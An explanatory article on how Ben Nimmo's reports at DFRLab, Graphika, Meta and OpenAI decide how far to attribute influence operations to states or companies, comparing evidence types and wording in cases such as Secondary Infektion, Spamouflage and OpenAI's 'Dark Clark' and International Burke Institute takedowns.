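# How Ben Nimmo's reports decide when to name a state or a company behind an influence operation

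## What does it take to say who is behind an influence operation?

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Its operators may run fake social media accounts, invent journalists or build websites that pose as news outlets. Attribution means publicly stating who those operators are or whom they serve. It is difficult partly because the operators hide their identities, and partly because much of what they do, such as posting, sharing and commenting, looks the same when ordinary users do it. A mistaken attribution accuses a government or company of something it did not do.

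Ben Nimmo, a British former journalist and NATO press officer, has faced that problem at four employers. He was a founding member of the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and worked there from 2016 to 2019, according to RSA Conference's speaker biography *Ben Nimmo*. He then became director of investigations at Graphika, a New York company that analyses social media. Facebook, now Meta, hired him in February 2021 to lead its global threat intelligence work, and in February 2024 he moved to OpenAI, where he is principal investigator (both dates are from Zakrzewski's 2024 profile, *Meet the Russian troll hunter who doesn’t trust kettles in US hotels*). Most of his findings appeared in team reports under an employer's name. *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020), a study of a Russian campaign of forgeries,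 had seven authors. Such a report may follow the team's or the company's rules, so a rule counts as Nimmo's own only where he has stated it himself.

### Origin, affiliation and direction

An attribution can contain up to three claims. Origin is the country the operators work from. Affiliation is the agency, company or group they belong to. Direction is who ordered or paid for the operation.

Suppose the operators of several ChatGPT accounts write their prompts in Russian, work Moscow office hours and connect through a VPN, which hides their location. An investigator could reasonably conclude that they are probably in Russia. But an intelligence officer, a junior employee at an advertising agency or an unpaid enthusiast could leave the same traces. Even if the investigator then found the agency's name in a document, they would still not know who had hired it.

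*Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a joint report from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence and its Ukrainian counterpart, describes similar levels of attribution. At the lowest level, investigators know only which territory the operation came from. At a higher level, they can tie individuals to an organisation, such as a foreign military, but don't know whether those people were carrying out government policy. Procurement contracts or similar records may then connect the organisation to a state. In the fullest attributions, investigators know which individuals did the work and under whose authority.

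A government's direction of an operation is also a matter of degree. Smith and colleagues borrow Jason Healey's ten-step scale for cyberattacks, which runs from "state-prohibited", where a government tries to stop the activity, to "state-integrated", where the attackers are part of the government's own forces. Between these, a "state-encouraged" operation is the work of third parties whom a government encourages as a matter of policy, while a "state-ordered" one uses proxies acting on the government's behalf. Showing that officials repeat the operation's claims may be enough to establish encouragement. To establish an order, an investigator needs proof of command, which is usually in private correspondence or accounts. Outsiders can therefore seldom show that a government commissioned an operation, even though they can often show that it suits the government.

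### The kinds of evidence and who can see them

Smith and colleagues were testing a framework from NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (2022). The framework divides evidence into three classes. Technical evidence consists of traces such as website registrations, internet addresses and payments. Behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work: when they post, how they create accounts, and which accounts repeat one another. Contextual evidence covers the content itself, its language and timing, and the politics around it. The evidence in each class differs depending on who holds the data, as this simplified version of the framework's grid shows.

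| Who holds it | Technical | Behavioural | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone (open source) | Website ownership, internet addresses, economic ties | Posts, shares, follows, cross-posting | Narratives, language, political setting, who benefits |
| A company (proprietary) | Data from the platform's internal systems | Fuller records of account activity | Suspected links to earlier takedowns |
| A government (classified) | Intercepted signals, company data under warrant | Intercepts and human sources | Secret geopolitical assessments |

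Whether to publish a name is a separate legal and ethical decision, which depends on whether publication is proportionate and whether it would expose a source or invite a lawsuit. Investigators may know who is behind an operation and still not name them.

Smith and colleagues think no single class of evidence is enough for a confident attribution. They illustrate this with the website fondfbr.ru, which had spread a false story about Ukraine deporting children to Spain. The registration record listed the site's owner only as a "Private Person". The site shared an IP address with about 1,700 others and used free security certificates that require no identity check. The report acknowledges that many harmless small websites match that description. The main evidence in the case is the site's public association with an organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who also founded Russia's best-known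 troll farm, the Internet Research Agency (IRA).

After the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked for substitute websites. Their explicit rule was to treat a site as RT's only if they found at least two technical matches, such as a shared internet address and a shared Google Analytics code (the number a site owner uses to count visitors). Smith and colleagues rate a shared code as strong evidence of common control, but Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, called it weak in an interview, First Draft's *Facebook’s ex-security chief on disinformation campaigns*. He said that the code is easy to fake and that people who build fake news sites copy one another's templates, code included. Requiring two matches is a sensible guard against accidental matches from copied templates, though a determined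 forger could satisfy the rule.

At DFRLab and Graphika, Nimmo worked mainly from open-source evidence. Sometimes this was enough to identify the operator, as when a website calling itself a "Youth Analysis Group" turned out to be registered in the name of the Finance Department of Russia's Far Eastern Military District. More often it was not. One network of supposedly independent websites copied so much from Iranian government sources that researchers could attribute it to pro-Iranian actors, but not to the Iranian government. *Network analysis and attribution*, a chapter Nimmo wrote for journalists while at Graphika, concludes that establishing who runs an operation "is seldom possible with open sources". Phone numbers, internet addresses and registration details could settle many cases, he wrote, but often only the platforms can see them. He therefore treated contact with the platforms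 as a vital part of an outside investigation.

At Meta, Nimmo did have access to account data from the company's own services. Platform investigators can see, for example, which account administers a Page and which technical signals connect accounts that appear unrelated. But they have this data only for their own service, and the public has to take much of what they report on trust. Smith and colleagues criticise platforms for announcing attributions without releasing the technical data behind them, which leaves outside researchers unable to judge the method.

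OpenAI's investigators have a different kind of platform evidence because they see what operators type into ChatGPT and the files they upload. This may include the instructions for writing a post, while a social network sees the finished post. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user writing articles about African politics who pasted in Russian-language edits and feedback and attributed them to a manager. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who uploaded a report on their own strategy, including how to set up accounts that would evade detection.

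This evidence has its own weakness, since operators can boast and plans may come to nothing. In a recorded talk from October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), Nimmo discussed a user, probably working for a Chinese government entity, who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a tool to monitor Uyghurs' travel. He said OpenAI had no evidence of whether anyone ever built it. OpenAI's investigators can partly make up for this weakness by searching the open internet for text their models produced, and much of the evidence in the published cases combines activity on the models with what investigators found online.

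### Facebook's account of 2018

On 31 July 2018, Facebook removed 32 Pages and accounts and declined to say who ran them. DFRLab, where Nimmo then worked, had helped with the takedown. The same day, Facebook published an explanation by Stamos of how it decided whom to name (Facebook, 2018). Nimmo joined the company two and a half years later.

Stamos separated the group that runs an operation from its real-world sponsor, which is close to the distinction between affiliation and direction. He wrote that Facebook had high confidence that the IRA was behind one of the campaigns around the 2016 US election. How far the Russian state directed the IRA was publicly debated, and most observers placed its role between "state-encouraged" and "state-ordered" on Healey's scale. Facebook could name the IRA without resolving that debate.

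He then described four methods of attribution and how far Facebook would rely on each:

- Political motivation means comparing an operation with a state's known goals. Facebook would not comment on this publicly, because it lacked an intelligence agency's sources.
- Coordination means signs that actors are working together. Sharing secrets, such as stolen data that nobody has yet published, counts for much more than open contact in a public forum.
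- Tools, techniques and procedures are an actor's working habits. Facebook would compare them with earlier cases but would not base an attribution on them alone.
- Technical forensics are the digital traces left behind. With high confidence in these, Facebook would publish its best attribution, especially if a partner's independent information was compatible.

None of the evidence Facebook was willing to use established who ran the 32 Pages and accounts. A known IRA account had been an administrator of one Page, but genuine political groups had also interacted with IRA content. The operators' working habits resembled the IRA's, but those habits were public knowledge by then and anyone could have copied them. The forensic evidence was insufficient. Facebook passed its technical findings to US law enforcement and named nobody. It still removed the Pages and accounts, because its rules against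 deception did not require it to know who was behind them. Three weeks later it took down another campaign and linked it to Russian military intelligence.

Facebook and the NATO framework treat motive differently. Smith and colleagues count who benefits as contextual evidence, though they want other kinds of evidence alongside it. Facebook's caution about motive seems the better guide for publishing a name, because a government's supporters and contractors may want exactly what the government wants.

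In the First Draft interview, Stamos added that Facebook had internal standards for its confidence in an attribution and, in effect, a second set for what it would say publicly. He said companies are reluctant to name anyone because they lose a lot if they are wrong and gain little if they are right. He also advised journalists to ask whether business interests or the safety of staff might explain a company's silence. Naming Russia was relatively easy for American technology firms because they had no offices there, while naming China or India was harder. Stamos had left Facebook long before Nimmo joined, so the 2018 post documents the practice Nimmo inherited but cannot show which rules still applied in 2021.

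### The layout of OpenAI's reports

OpenAI's threat reports usually divide a case study into four parts. "Actor" describes who the company banned and what it believes about their location and connections. "Behavior" covers what they did, and "Completions" covers what they had the model produce. "Impact" covers how far the results spread, which OpenAI often rates for influence operations on a six-step scale that Nimmo devised at Graphika.

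The arrangement resembles the "Disinformation ABC" (actors, behaviour and content) devised by Camille François, Nimmo's co-author at Graphika. In his chapter for journalists, Nimmo adapted it to begin with the asset, meaning the suspicious account or website, because outside investigators have nothing else to start from. The OpenAI reports begin with the actor, though investigators often identify the actor last.

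Keeping the parts separate prevents investigators from substituting one kind of evidence for another. A user connected to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The tweet posted by an account with over 600,000 followers had more than 150,000 views, while one posted by an account with 827 followers had 57. The posting account therefore probably mattered far more than the AI-written text.

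The attribution appears in the "Actor" paragraph, where small differences in wording matter. OpenAI said the user with the Russian-speaking manager likely originated in Russia but named no employer, even though a manager implies an organisation. In the Rybar case, it named the network and said that at least some of the accounts probably originated in Russia. It claimed less about a group of Korean-speaking malware developers in its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Their language, active hours and themes fitted what security researchers know of North Korean hackers, but OpenAI said it could not independently attribute the activity.

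The June 2026 report, which lists no authors, contains two Chinese cases in which OpenAI identified the operators with different degrees of precision. In both, the operators wrote in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs, and OpenAI judged that they were likely in China. It said one group likely belonged to the social media team of a private technology company working for provincial governments, but it did not name the company or publish documents that would let a reader check the claim. The other group used vocabulary typical of China's public security system and asked for risk assessments of protests and police incidents. OpenAI inferred that this group supported the Communist Party's interests but "could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation".

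### What Nimmo has said about naming

*Network analysis and attribution* contains Nimmo's fullest statement on attribution. "Attribution is a question of self-restraint," Nimmo wrote. He argued that researchers should imagine being asked how they can prove that the accused ran the operation, and should not make the accusation if they cannot answer with confidence. His reason was that one unsupported accusation can discredit all the sound work that came before it.

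In the October 2025 talk, Nimmo was similarly cautious about a Russian operation that OpenAI calls "Stop News". It criticised Ukraine and praised Russia's role in Africa, which made government involvement look probable, but its operators also wrote promotional material for small companies in northwestern Russia and for unlicensed online gambling. Such work would be odd for a state unit but normal for a public relations firm with several clients. Nimmo said it is always a mistake to conclude that a government runs an operation because the operation serves that country's interests. The accompanying report said the activity "appeared consistent with an operation run by a marketing company". OpenAI had inferred the type of employer from the mix of work, but did not identify the firm or whoever was paying for the political part.

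Nimmo does not say how much proof is enough to name who is behind an operation, either in his chapter or in his interview with EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's counter-disinformation project. In the chapter, he recommends scoring confidence as high, moderate or low, with written reasons, but the scores cover whether an account belongs to an operation, not who runs it. In the interview, he described human behaviour as a more lasting clue than technology. In its 2018 post, Facebook asked for high confidence without defining it. Smith and colleagues want every grade of confidence to be explicitly defined, so that different analysts mean the same thing by it.

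Neither Nimmo nor any of his four employers appears to have published a fixed threshold for naming a state or a company. Readers have to infer the working standards from the reports, by comparing the evidence in each case with how far the report went in naming who was responsible.

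## When do the reports name a country and stop there?

Nimmo's teams at DFRLab and Graphika studied Secondary Infektion for more than a year and attributed it to Russia, but never found out who in Russia ran it. In a June 2020 study, Nimmo and his colleagues counted at least 2,500 pieces of content on more than 300 platforms, dating from 2014 to 2020. They described the operator as a persistent actor from Russia, working in parallel to the Internet Research Agency and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Researchers had no name for this actor, so they called it Secondary Infektion too.

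### The evidence for Russia

On 6 May 2019, Facebook removed 16 accounts, four Pages and one Instagram account that it had traced to Russia. It had given DFRLab their names shortly beforehand, and a team that included Nimmo used them as the starting point for a wider search. The team published its findings in Aleksejeva, Andriukaitis and colleagues (2019), *Operation “Secondary Infektion”*. An operator would open an account on a site such as Medium or Reddit, post one false story, often with a forged document, and abandon the account the same day. Other fake accounts then posted longer versions in several languages, citing the first post as their source. Still others promoted the story on social media.

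One forgery shows how the team got from Facebook's short list to the wider operation. On 1 August 2018, a new, anonymous account on funnyjunk.com posted a fake tweet in which US senator Marco Rubio supposedly accused GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, of planning to use deepfakes to help the Democrats. The team searched Rubio's account and an archive of politicians' deleted tweets and found no such message. The day after the forgery appeared, one of the Facebook accounts already tied to Russia shared it in three groups. Without that share, the team would have had little reason to connect the forgery with Russia.

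Facebook based its attribution on technical signals that DFRLab could not see, so DFRLab could only check whether public evidence was consistent with that attribution. Many of the stories attacked Ukraine's government or presented events in Venezuela and Syria from the Kremlin's standpoint. One relied on an apparently forged European Commission letter opposing a prize for Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. The English contained mistakes typical of Russian speakers, as in the headline "Why the Democrats collude with Ukraine?"

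A year later, the Graphika study added evidence about timing. According to its closing chapter, *Lessons Learned and Questions Unanswered*, the operation began in Russian with attacks on the Russian opposition. It turned to Ukraine just as Russia annexed Crimea. Its first attack on Turkey appeared on 1 December 2015, a week after Turkish forces shot down a Russian jet.

Some of these clues are stronger than others. The language errors suggest that the writers' first language was Russian, but Russian speakers live in many countries, and Graphika called such errors "wholly insufficient for attribution alone". The content shows whose side the operators took. Only Facebook's technical signals directly concerned where the operators were, and readers had to take those on trust. The timing makes Facebook's finding easier to accept, because an impostor would have had to follow changes in Russian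 foreign policy for six years, mostly without an audience.

### Why nobody named an agency

DFRLab's report carried the subtitle "A suspected Russian intelligence operation". That suspicion rested on the operation's single-use accounts. Marketers and influencers want followers, which an account abandoned after one post can never gain. Operators who give up followers presumably care more about staying hidden, as intelligence officers do. In the foreword, however, the team said only that the operator was "possibly an intelligence agency" and that open sources could not identify a particular Russian actor with high confidence. The subtitle went a little further than the evidence. The team said better evidence was probably on the platforms' servers, above all Medium's, and with the email services that the operators had used to create their personas.

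By 2020 Graphika had far more material, but it was more cautious about naming the institution responsible. It called Secondary Infektion "an unidentified threat actor". The operator had money, patience, professional secrecy and little apparent pressure to produce popular content, but Graphika considered these traits too general for a precise attribution. Comparison with known Russian operators gave reasons to doubt two suspects but did not point to another. The Internet Research Agency was much better at engaging an audience, and the GRU concentrated more on military operations and genuine leaks.

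The extra material could not settle the question because most of it was of the same kind. More forged stories might make the operation's habits clearer, but they would not contain a payroll record or an internal email. Graphika also left out any item it could not assign to the operation with high confidence, accepting that its collection was probably incomplete. That made the attribution to Russia safer, since an item from another group could have distorted the pattern.

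### The leaked trade papers

In October 2019, anonymous Reddit accounts posted British government documents about trade talks with the United States. The documents became a major story in that year's British election campaign. Nimmo published a first report on them on 2 December. Graphika said in the report's summary that the people spreading the documents wanted to hide their identities and used methods resembling those of Secondary Infektion, but it did not say that the same people were behind both.

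The trade papers were spread in a similar way to Secondary Infektion's stories. Secondary Infektion typically used an account for a single burst of activity. One Reddit user, u/McDownes, posted a comment 70 seconds after opening the account and never posted again. Two obscure accounts spread the trade papers, and thirteen more, all opened on one day, seem to have existed only to vote for the posts. But the trade papers were genuine, while all the operation's earlier stories relied on forgeries.

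DFRLab had publicly described the operation's methods five months earlier, so someone else could have copied them. This was a practical concern because in the same month DFRLab published an article about a Latvian operation that, according to its headline, had "mimicked Secondary Infektion tactics". For much the same reason, Facebook had ruled out attributing an operation based on working habits alone in its 2018 post.

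On 6 December, acting on information from Graphika, Reddit banned 61 accounts and one forum. Nimmo's second report, *UK Trade Leaks and Secondary Infektion* (2019), found that fifteen of the accounts were involved in the leak, eight had spread stories that DFRLab had already exposed, and 38 were new to researchers. One of the new accounts dated from the day the leak began and had posted in Russian about Navalny. The report's subtitle referred to "a Known Russian Operation". Within days, Graphika had gone from noting a resemblance to identifying the operation, because Reddit had confirmed the connection.

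Reddit relied on other people's attribution to Russia, though. It said the accounts belonged to a campaign "that has been reported as originating from Russia" and made no independent finding. The ban is therefore good evidence that Secondary Infektion spread the papers, but it adds little to the case that Secondary Infektion was Russian.

Nimmo also separated the question of who spread the documents from how they were obtained. He wrote in his second report that it was still unclear whether an insider had leaked them or a hacker had stolen them. The British government went further in July 2020, though it also named no agency. Dominic Raab, then foreign secretary, told Parliament that Russian actors had almost certainly tried to interfere in the election by amplifying the illicitly acquired documents online.

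### "Tech and Tariffs"

Several of OpenAI's attributions also stop at naming a country, even though OpenAI can draw on users' prompts. OpenAI calls the June 2026 case with the public-security vocabulary "Tech and Tariffs". The users in that case also wanted assessments of school-bullying incidents, crowd movements in Shanghai, petitioners and traffic enforcement. One user called their social media accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments, and told ChatGPT to produce material that would benefit China.

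A police officer or a contractor who monitors public opinion for the police could have written those prompts, so the vocabulary can identify the writer's line of work but not their employer. The operators in the same report's other case, "Data Center Bandwagon", probably worked for a government contractor. OpenAI had connected a different user with Chinese law enforcement in February 2026, but it did not apply that finding to this group.

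OpenAI was less restrained about a set of accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. It judged them likely to be part of the same network, although none appeared to have posted text from its models. The open-source evidence was that these accounts repeatedly interacted with and amplified accounts from "Tech and Tariffs". Once, accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours, and OpenAI checked that every account quoting it looked fake. This is better evidence that the accounts coordinated on X than that the people running them had a common employer. OpenAI was also investigating an attack on itself, and the accounts are harder for outsiders to check because X appears to have suspended them.

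One of the X accounts had also shared images that an earlier Chinese operation had used. OpenAI was right to say this was not enough to show that the two operations were connected, because images circulate freely.

### The International Burke Institute

Two months later, OpenAI banned accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) said the accounts "very likely originated in Russia". The users wrote their prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. One repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian of activity on about a dozen Telegram channels focused on Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye.

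OpenAI had said only "likely" for "Tech and Tariffs", where the users wrote in Chinese and used VPNs. The published evidence of location is not obviously stronger in the Burke case. The instruction to hide Russian phrasing shows an intent to deceive, but a Russian speaker in another country could have given it. The extra confidence may come from account data that OpenAI did not publish or just from a different choice of words, and readers cannot tell which.

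OpenAI's models had not written the articles on the Institute's website, so the site had to be connected to the banned users in another way. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Another article, about Germany, mentioned "the Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages, and Germans call a coalition of socialists, liberals and greens a traffic-light coalition. The article was probably a machine translation from a Slavic language, but that doesn't show that its author was Russian. The banned users' text also appeared on accounts bearing the Institute's name and logo. This connects them to the site more strongly than promoting it would, because posting from the site's official accounts requires access to those accounts.

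OpenAI also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the Institute at conferences and in article submissions. It said it could not determine their relationship to the Institute or to the operators in Russia, and it did not name them. They might have taken part knowingly or believed the Institute was genuine. Naming them would have linked them to a Russian covert operation based only on a conference appearance.

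The Institute issued a statement disputing press coverage of OpenAI's findings. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt, a former director of the US intelligence community's Foreign Malign Influence Center, noted that the statement was unsigned and did not address UNICEF's denial of a partnership the website still claimed. Brandt also reported that Meta had acted against related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI. These details strengthen the case that the Institute was deceptive, but they don't help identify which Russians were behind it.

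### "Dark Clark"

The third case came closest to naming an organisation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) described a Russian operation in Latin America that the company called "Dark Clark". The operators used the invented identity of Mia Clark to hire local researchers for a body called the Social Research Center. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to a specific actor but said evidence suggested connections to Politology, also known as La Compania. Politology is reportedly a successor to Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations.

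Lautman (2026) listed the overlaps in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*. The operators claimed credit for an invented story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Others had already linked both to Politology. The operators also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner, Prigozhin's mercenary group. OpenAI said it could not determine whether one organisation was behind both operations.

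The operators' claims of credit are weaker evidence than they seem. The operators used ChatGPT to write reports for superiors whom OpenAI did not identify, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In some of those reports, they took credit for events they had not caused, so they could have claimed Politology's work to impress a superior too. The questions about Politology are also ambiguous, since an employee, a rival or a curious newcomer might ask them.

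The two operations also shared aims. Internal documents obtained by the journalism consortium Forbidden Stories show that Politology, which the consortium calls "The Company", planned in 2024 to discourage military support for Ukraine in Argentina and to damage Milei's reputation. Dark Clark attacked Ukraine and meddled in Argentine politics. But two contractors working for the same client would have aims in common too, so this overlap does not establish that one company ran both operations.

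Naming Politology would also have implied a claim about the Russian state. Lautman reports that Forbidden Stories and its partners had concluded from leaked documents that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, had taken over the network. Many readers would have combined the two findings and concluded that the SVR ran Dark Clark. OpenAI would then have been responsible for an accusation based partly on its own uncertain match and partly on documents that others had obtained.

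### What "likely" means

OpenAI's wording in these cases varies even for the same accounts. In the introduction to the Burke report, OpenAI described the accounts as "originating in Russia", without qualification, and a few paragraphs later said that they "very likely originated" there. The June report has "PRC-linked" in its title, "likely originated in China" in the main text and "influence operators from China" in the conclusion.

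OpenAI's earlier *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) has a similar inconsistency. The summary describes the banned accounts as "linked to" a Chinese operation, while the main text calls them "potentially affiliated" with it. The second phrase casts doubt only on whether the accounts belonged to the operation, and OpenAI expressed no doubt that the operation came from China. It said that the operation's social media accounts somewhat resembled Spamouflage, a large pro-Beijing network of fake accounts, but that it had found no technical links between the two.

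| OpenAI's words | Case | What the words qualify |
|---|---|---|
| "originating in" | International Burke Institute, introduction | The accounts' country, stated as fact |
| "very likely originated" | International Burke Institute, "Actor" paragraph | The same accounts' country |
| "likely originated" | "Tech and Tariffs" | The accounts' country |
| "potentially affiliated" | "Nine–emdash Line", main text | Whether the accounts belonged to the operation |
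| "linked to" | "Nine–emdash Line", summary | The same relationship, with no stated doubt |
| "consistent with" | "Tech and Tariffs" | Whether the users' vocabulary fits people in public security |

OpenAI does not define any of these terms in the reports that use them. "Consistent with" is the easiest to read too much into, because it means only that the evidence fits an explanation, and the same evidence may fit others just as well. According to NPR, OpenAI used the phrase in the Iranian half of the October 2026 report, for a campaign that "appeared consistent with a commercial actor". OpenAI could not identify that actor.

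For US intelligence analysts, Intelligence Community Directive 203 defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 per cent. OpenAI has not said in these reports that it follows the directive, so its use of these words may not match those figures.

Because OpenAI does not define words like "likely", nobody can measure how good its attributions are. With a fixed scale, one could collect every claim that OpenAI had called "likely" and count how many proved correct. If nine in ten did, OpenAI would be too cautious, and if only four in ten did, it would be overconfident. Without a scale, almost any result is consistent with "likely". Even with definitions, many claims could not be checked, because the truth about a covert operation often never comes out. But readers could at least tell whether the Burke attribution was firmer than the one for "Tech and Tariffs",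 and defining the words would take OpenAI very little effort.

A plain statement of what investigators don't know is useful even without a scale. Graphika's claim that the trade leak only resembled Secondary Infektion left a specific question open, which Reddit answered within days. By stating that it could not connect Dark Clark to a single organisation, OpenAI similarly showed other investigators what to look for. They might start with subscription invoices. In July 2026, according to Lautman, the research group INPACT found that Politology had been paying for ChatGPT accounts, but it did not establish whether those accounts were connected to Dark Clark.

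People who retell the story can easily drop such limits. In November 2026, BlackSeaNews' Ukrainian article *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту* reported that, according to the researchers, Politology had run Dark Clark. The summary of Dubrovsky's (Дубровский) *“Темная Кларк” Кремля*, a Russian-language article for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, blamed Russia's "special services".

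## What evidence linked operations to Chinese law enforcement?

*Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests* (Nimmo, Eib and Tamora, 2019), Nimmo's first report on Spamouflage, suggested that no state was running the network. The investigation started from more than 3.5 million tweets that Twitter had published after removing accounts it linked to the Chinese state. Several of those accounts repeatedly shared videos from Rumor Shredder, a YouTube channel that mostly attacked Guo Wengui, a Chinese billionaire living in New York. The Graphika team searched for the videos' headlines and found more accounts promoting them on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook. From June 2019, many of these accounts also attacked the Hong Kong protesters. They hid their political posts among cat videos, recipes and other spam, which is how the network got its name.

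The operators did shoddy work. One YouTube channel, which had built its audience on episodes of a 1970s British sitcom, posted nothing for more than two years and then returned with a video supporting Hong Kong's extradition law. Some Facebook accounts had apparently belonged to young men in Bangladesh, and when one of them switched to Chinese, a friend asked in Bengali what he had said. Four YouTube accounts posted clips that cut off after two seconds.

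The team inferred from the operation's haste, cheap accounts and tiny audiences that "it was not a state-backed operation" but a smaller network run by "unknown individuals". It also said it could not tell whether Rumor Shredder's operators or unaffiliated supporters controlled the other YouTube accounts.

The team was right not to name anyone, but it had little basis for doubting state backing. Its report cited research by DFRLab and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which found that the state-linked Twitter accounts were mostly spam accounts bought in bulk. Five of those accounts had shared the same Rumor Shredder video within four days in October 2018. The quality of the work was weak evidence of who employed the operators, just as Secondary Infektion's careful secrecy was weak evidence of who ran that operation.

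In its fourth report on Spamouflage, Graphika found that the network had rebuilt itself after repeated takedowns and had reached influencers in Latin America, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. This persistence suggests that the network was probably not run by a few enthusiasts, but a paid contractor could have run it.

### The complaint against 34 police officers

In April 2023, American prosecutors charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police, with harassing Chinese nationals in the New York area and elsewhere in the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, the officers belonged to a task force called the 912 Special Project Working Group, which allegedly worked from a ministry facility in Beijing and created thousands of fake accounts. In one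 example from the court documents, reported by Stars and Stripes (2023), a Facebook user supposedly from the Philippines posted a video mocking a critic who had fled to New York. Other users joined in, including one named Lacey Sutton, who called him disgusting in Chinese.

Prosecutors had evidence from inside the group, which Graphika lacked. According to the press release, investigators obtained a guide that taught new members to open accounts with temporary email addresses and to avoid seeming to flood a platform. They also found official directions to produce articles and videos on set themes, and the complaint describes a standing order from headquarters to harass one critic. SC Media quotes an FBI affidavit that drew on the group's "internal records and communications" and described officers working around the clock in shifts of four to ten.

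If the documents are authentic, they establish origin, affiliation and direction at once. But these are allegations, and with all 34 defendants believed to be in China, a trial was unlikely. The press release supports the claim that Chinese police run networks of fake accounts, but it does not mention Spamouflage.

### What Meta published and what it kept private

Four months later, Meta said Spamouflage had links to the police. In *Adversarial Threat Report*, Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues (2023) announced that Meta had removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 Groups and 15 Instagram accounts. They had started from public reporting about attacks on a human rights organisation and traced the activity to more than 50 platforms and forums.

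Meta gave several reasons for treating all this as one operation. Clusters of accounts in different parts of China, some hundreds of miles apart, used the same proxy servers, which hide a user's location. Hundreds of accounts posted identical comments about their supposed personal experiences. Some of these comments still had what looked like a serial number attached, as if someone had copied them from a numbered list. The same misspelt headlines, such as "Rummors and truth of COVID-19", appeared on different sites, and Meta published a selection so that other researchers could search for them. Nimmo told Michigan Public (2023) that researchers had long suspected the clusters belonged together but had been unable to prove it.

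The timing of the activity was also evidence that the operators worked in China. Each cluster was busy in the mid-morning and early afternoon, Beijing time, paused for lunch and supper, and became active one last time in the evening. This pattern suggests people were working shifts, perhaps in an office.

Meta said it had found "links to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement", but it did not say which agency they were associated with, how many people it had identified or what the links were. The published evidence would fit a propaganda department or a private contractor just as well, since either could run shifts and distribute lists of comments. Meta presumably had account data that pointed to particular people. Outsiders can't check the link to the police, though they can check much of the case that Spamouflage was a single operation.

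The American complaint makes Meta's conclusion more plausible, but the two accounts do not fully match. The 912 group allegedly worked around the clock from a facility in Beijing, while Meta described offices across China where work stopped for meals. If both descriptions are right, the 912 group cannot have been all of Spamouflage. It may have been one part of it or a separate police operation with similar targets.

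### What "individuals associated with" means

Meta's formula is that the accounts have "links to" people "associated with" an institution, and both phrases are loose. They would fit serving officers acting on orders, but also a contractor, a retired officer or an employee acting without permission. The formula therefore only partly identifies the operators' affiliation, and it does not show whether the institution directed them.

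Meta was less precise in the Chinese case than in a Turkish case in the same report, where it linked a network to individuals including some "associated with Turkuaz Gazetesi, an online news outlet". There, Meta named the organisation, though it didn't specify what those people did for it. In the Chinese case, "law enforcement" could mean the ministry in Beijing or a county police station.

Goldstein (2024) criticised this kind of wording in *Old Meets New in Online Influence*. Meta had connected a Lebanese network to people with links to two media companies, and he wrote that such vague language obscures whether those people were junior employees or the chief executive. He still regards platform reports as some of the strongest attributions in the field, because platforms have private data, and thinks Meta has a reputational incentive to get these links right.

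The phrase "individuals associated with" also lets platforms, which seldom see who ordered an operation, publish what they know about the operators without accusing a government of giving the order. That justifies not claiming that the police ran Spamouflage, but not leaving out how many individuals Meta had found or whether they were serving officers. Meta could probably have disclosed either fact without revealing its methods.

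### The same words for the US military

Meta had already used this wording for Americans in November 2022, when its *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) reported links between "individuals associated with the US military" and 39 Facebook accounts, 16 Pages, two Groups and 26 Instagram accounts. The operators posed as locals in the countries they targeted, including Afghanistan, Iran, Iraq and several Central Asian states. They praised the US military and criticised Iran, China and Russia. They posted mainly during business hours on the US East Coast and spent about $2,500 on advertising, paid for in dollars and pounds.

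Meta linked a covert operation to its own country's armed forces, but it named no unit or command and did not explain how it had found the links. Malwarebytes' *Meta finds connection between rogue social media campaign and members of US* pointed out that nobody had said whether contractors or military personnel had created the accounts. Meta was later just as vague about the Chinese police.

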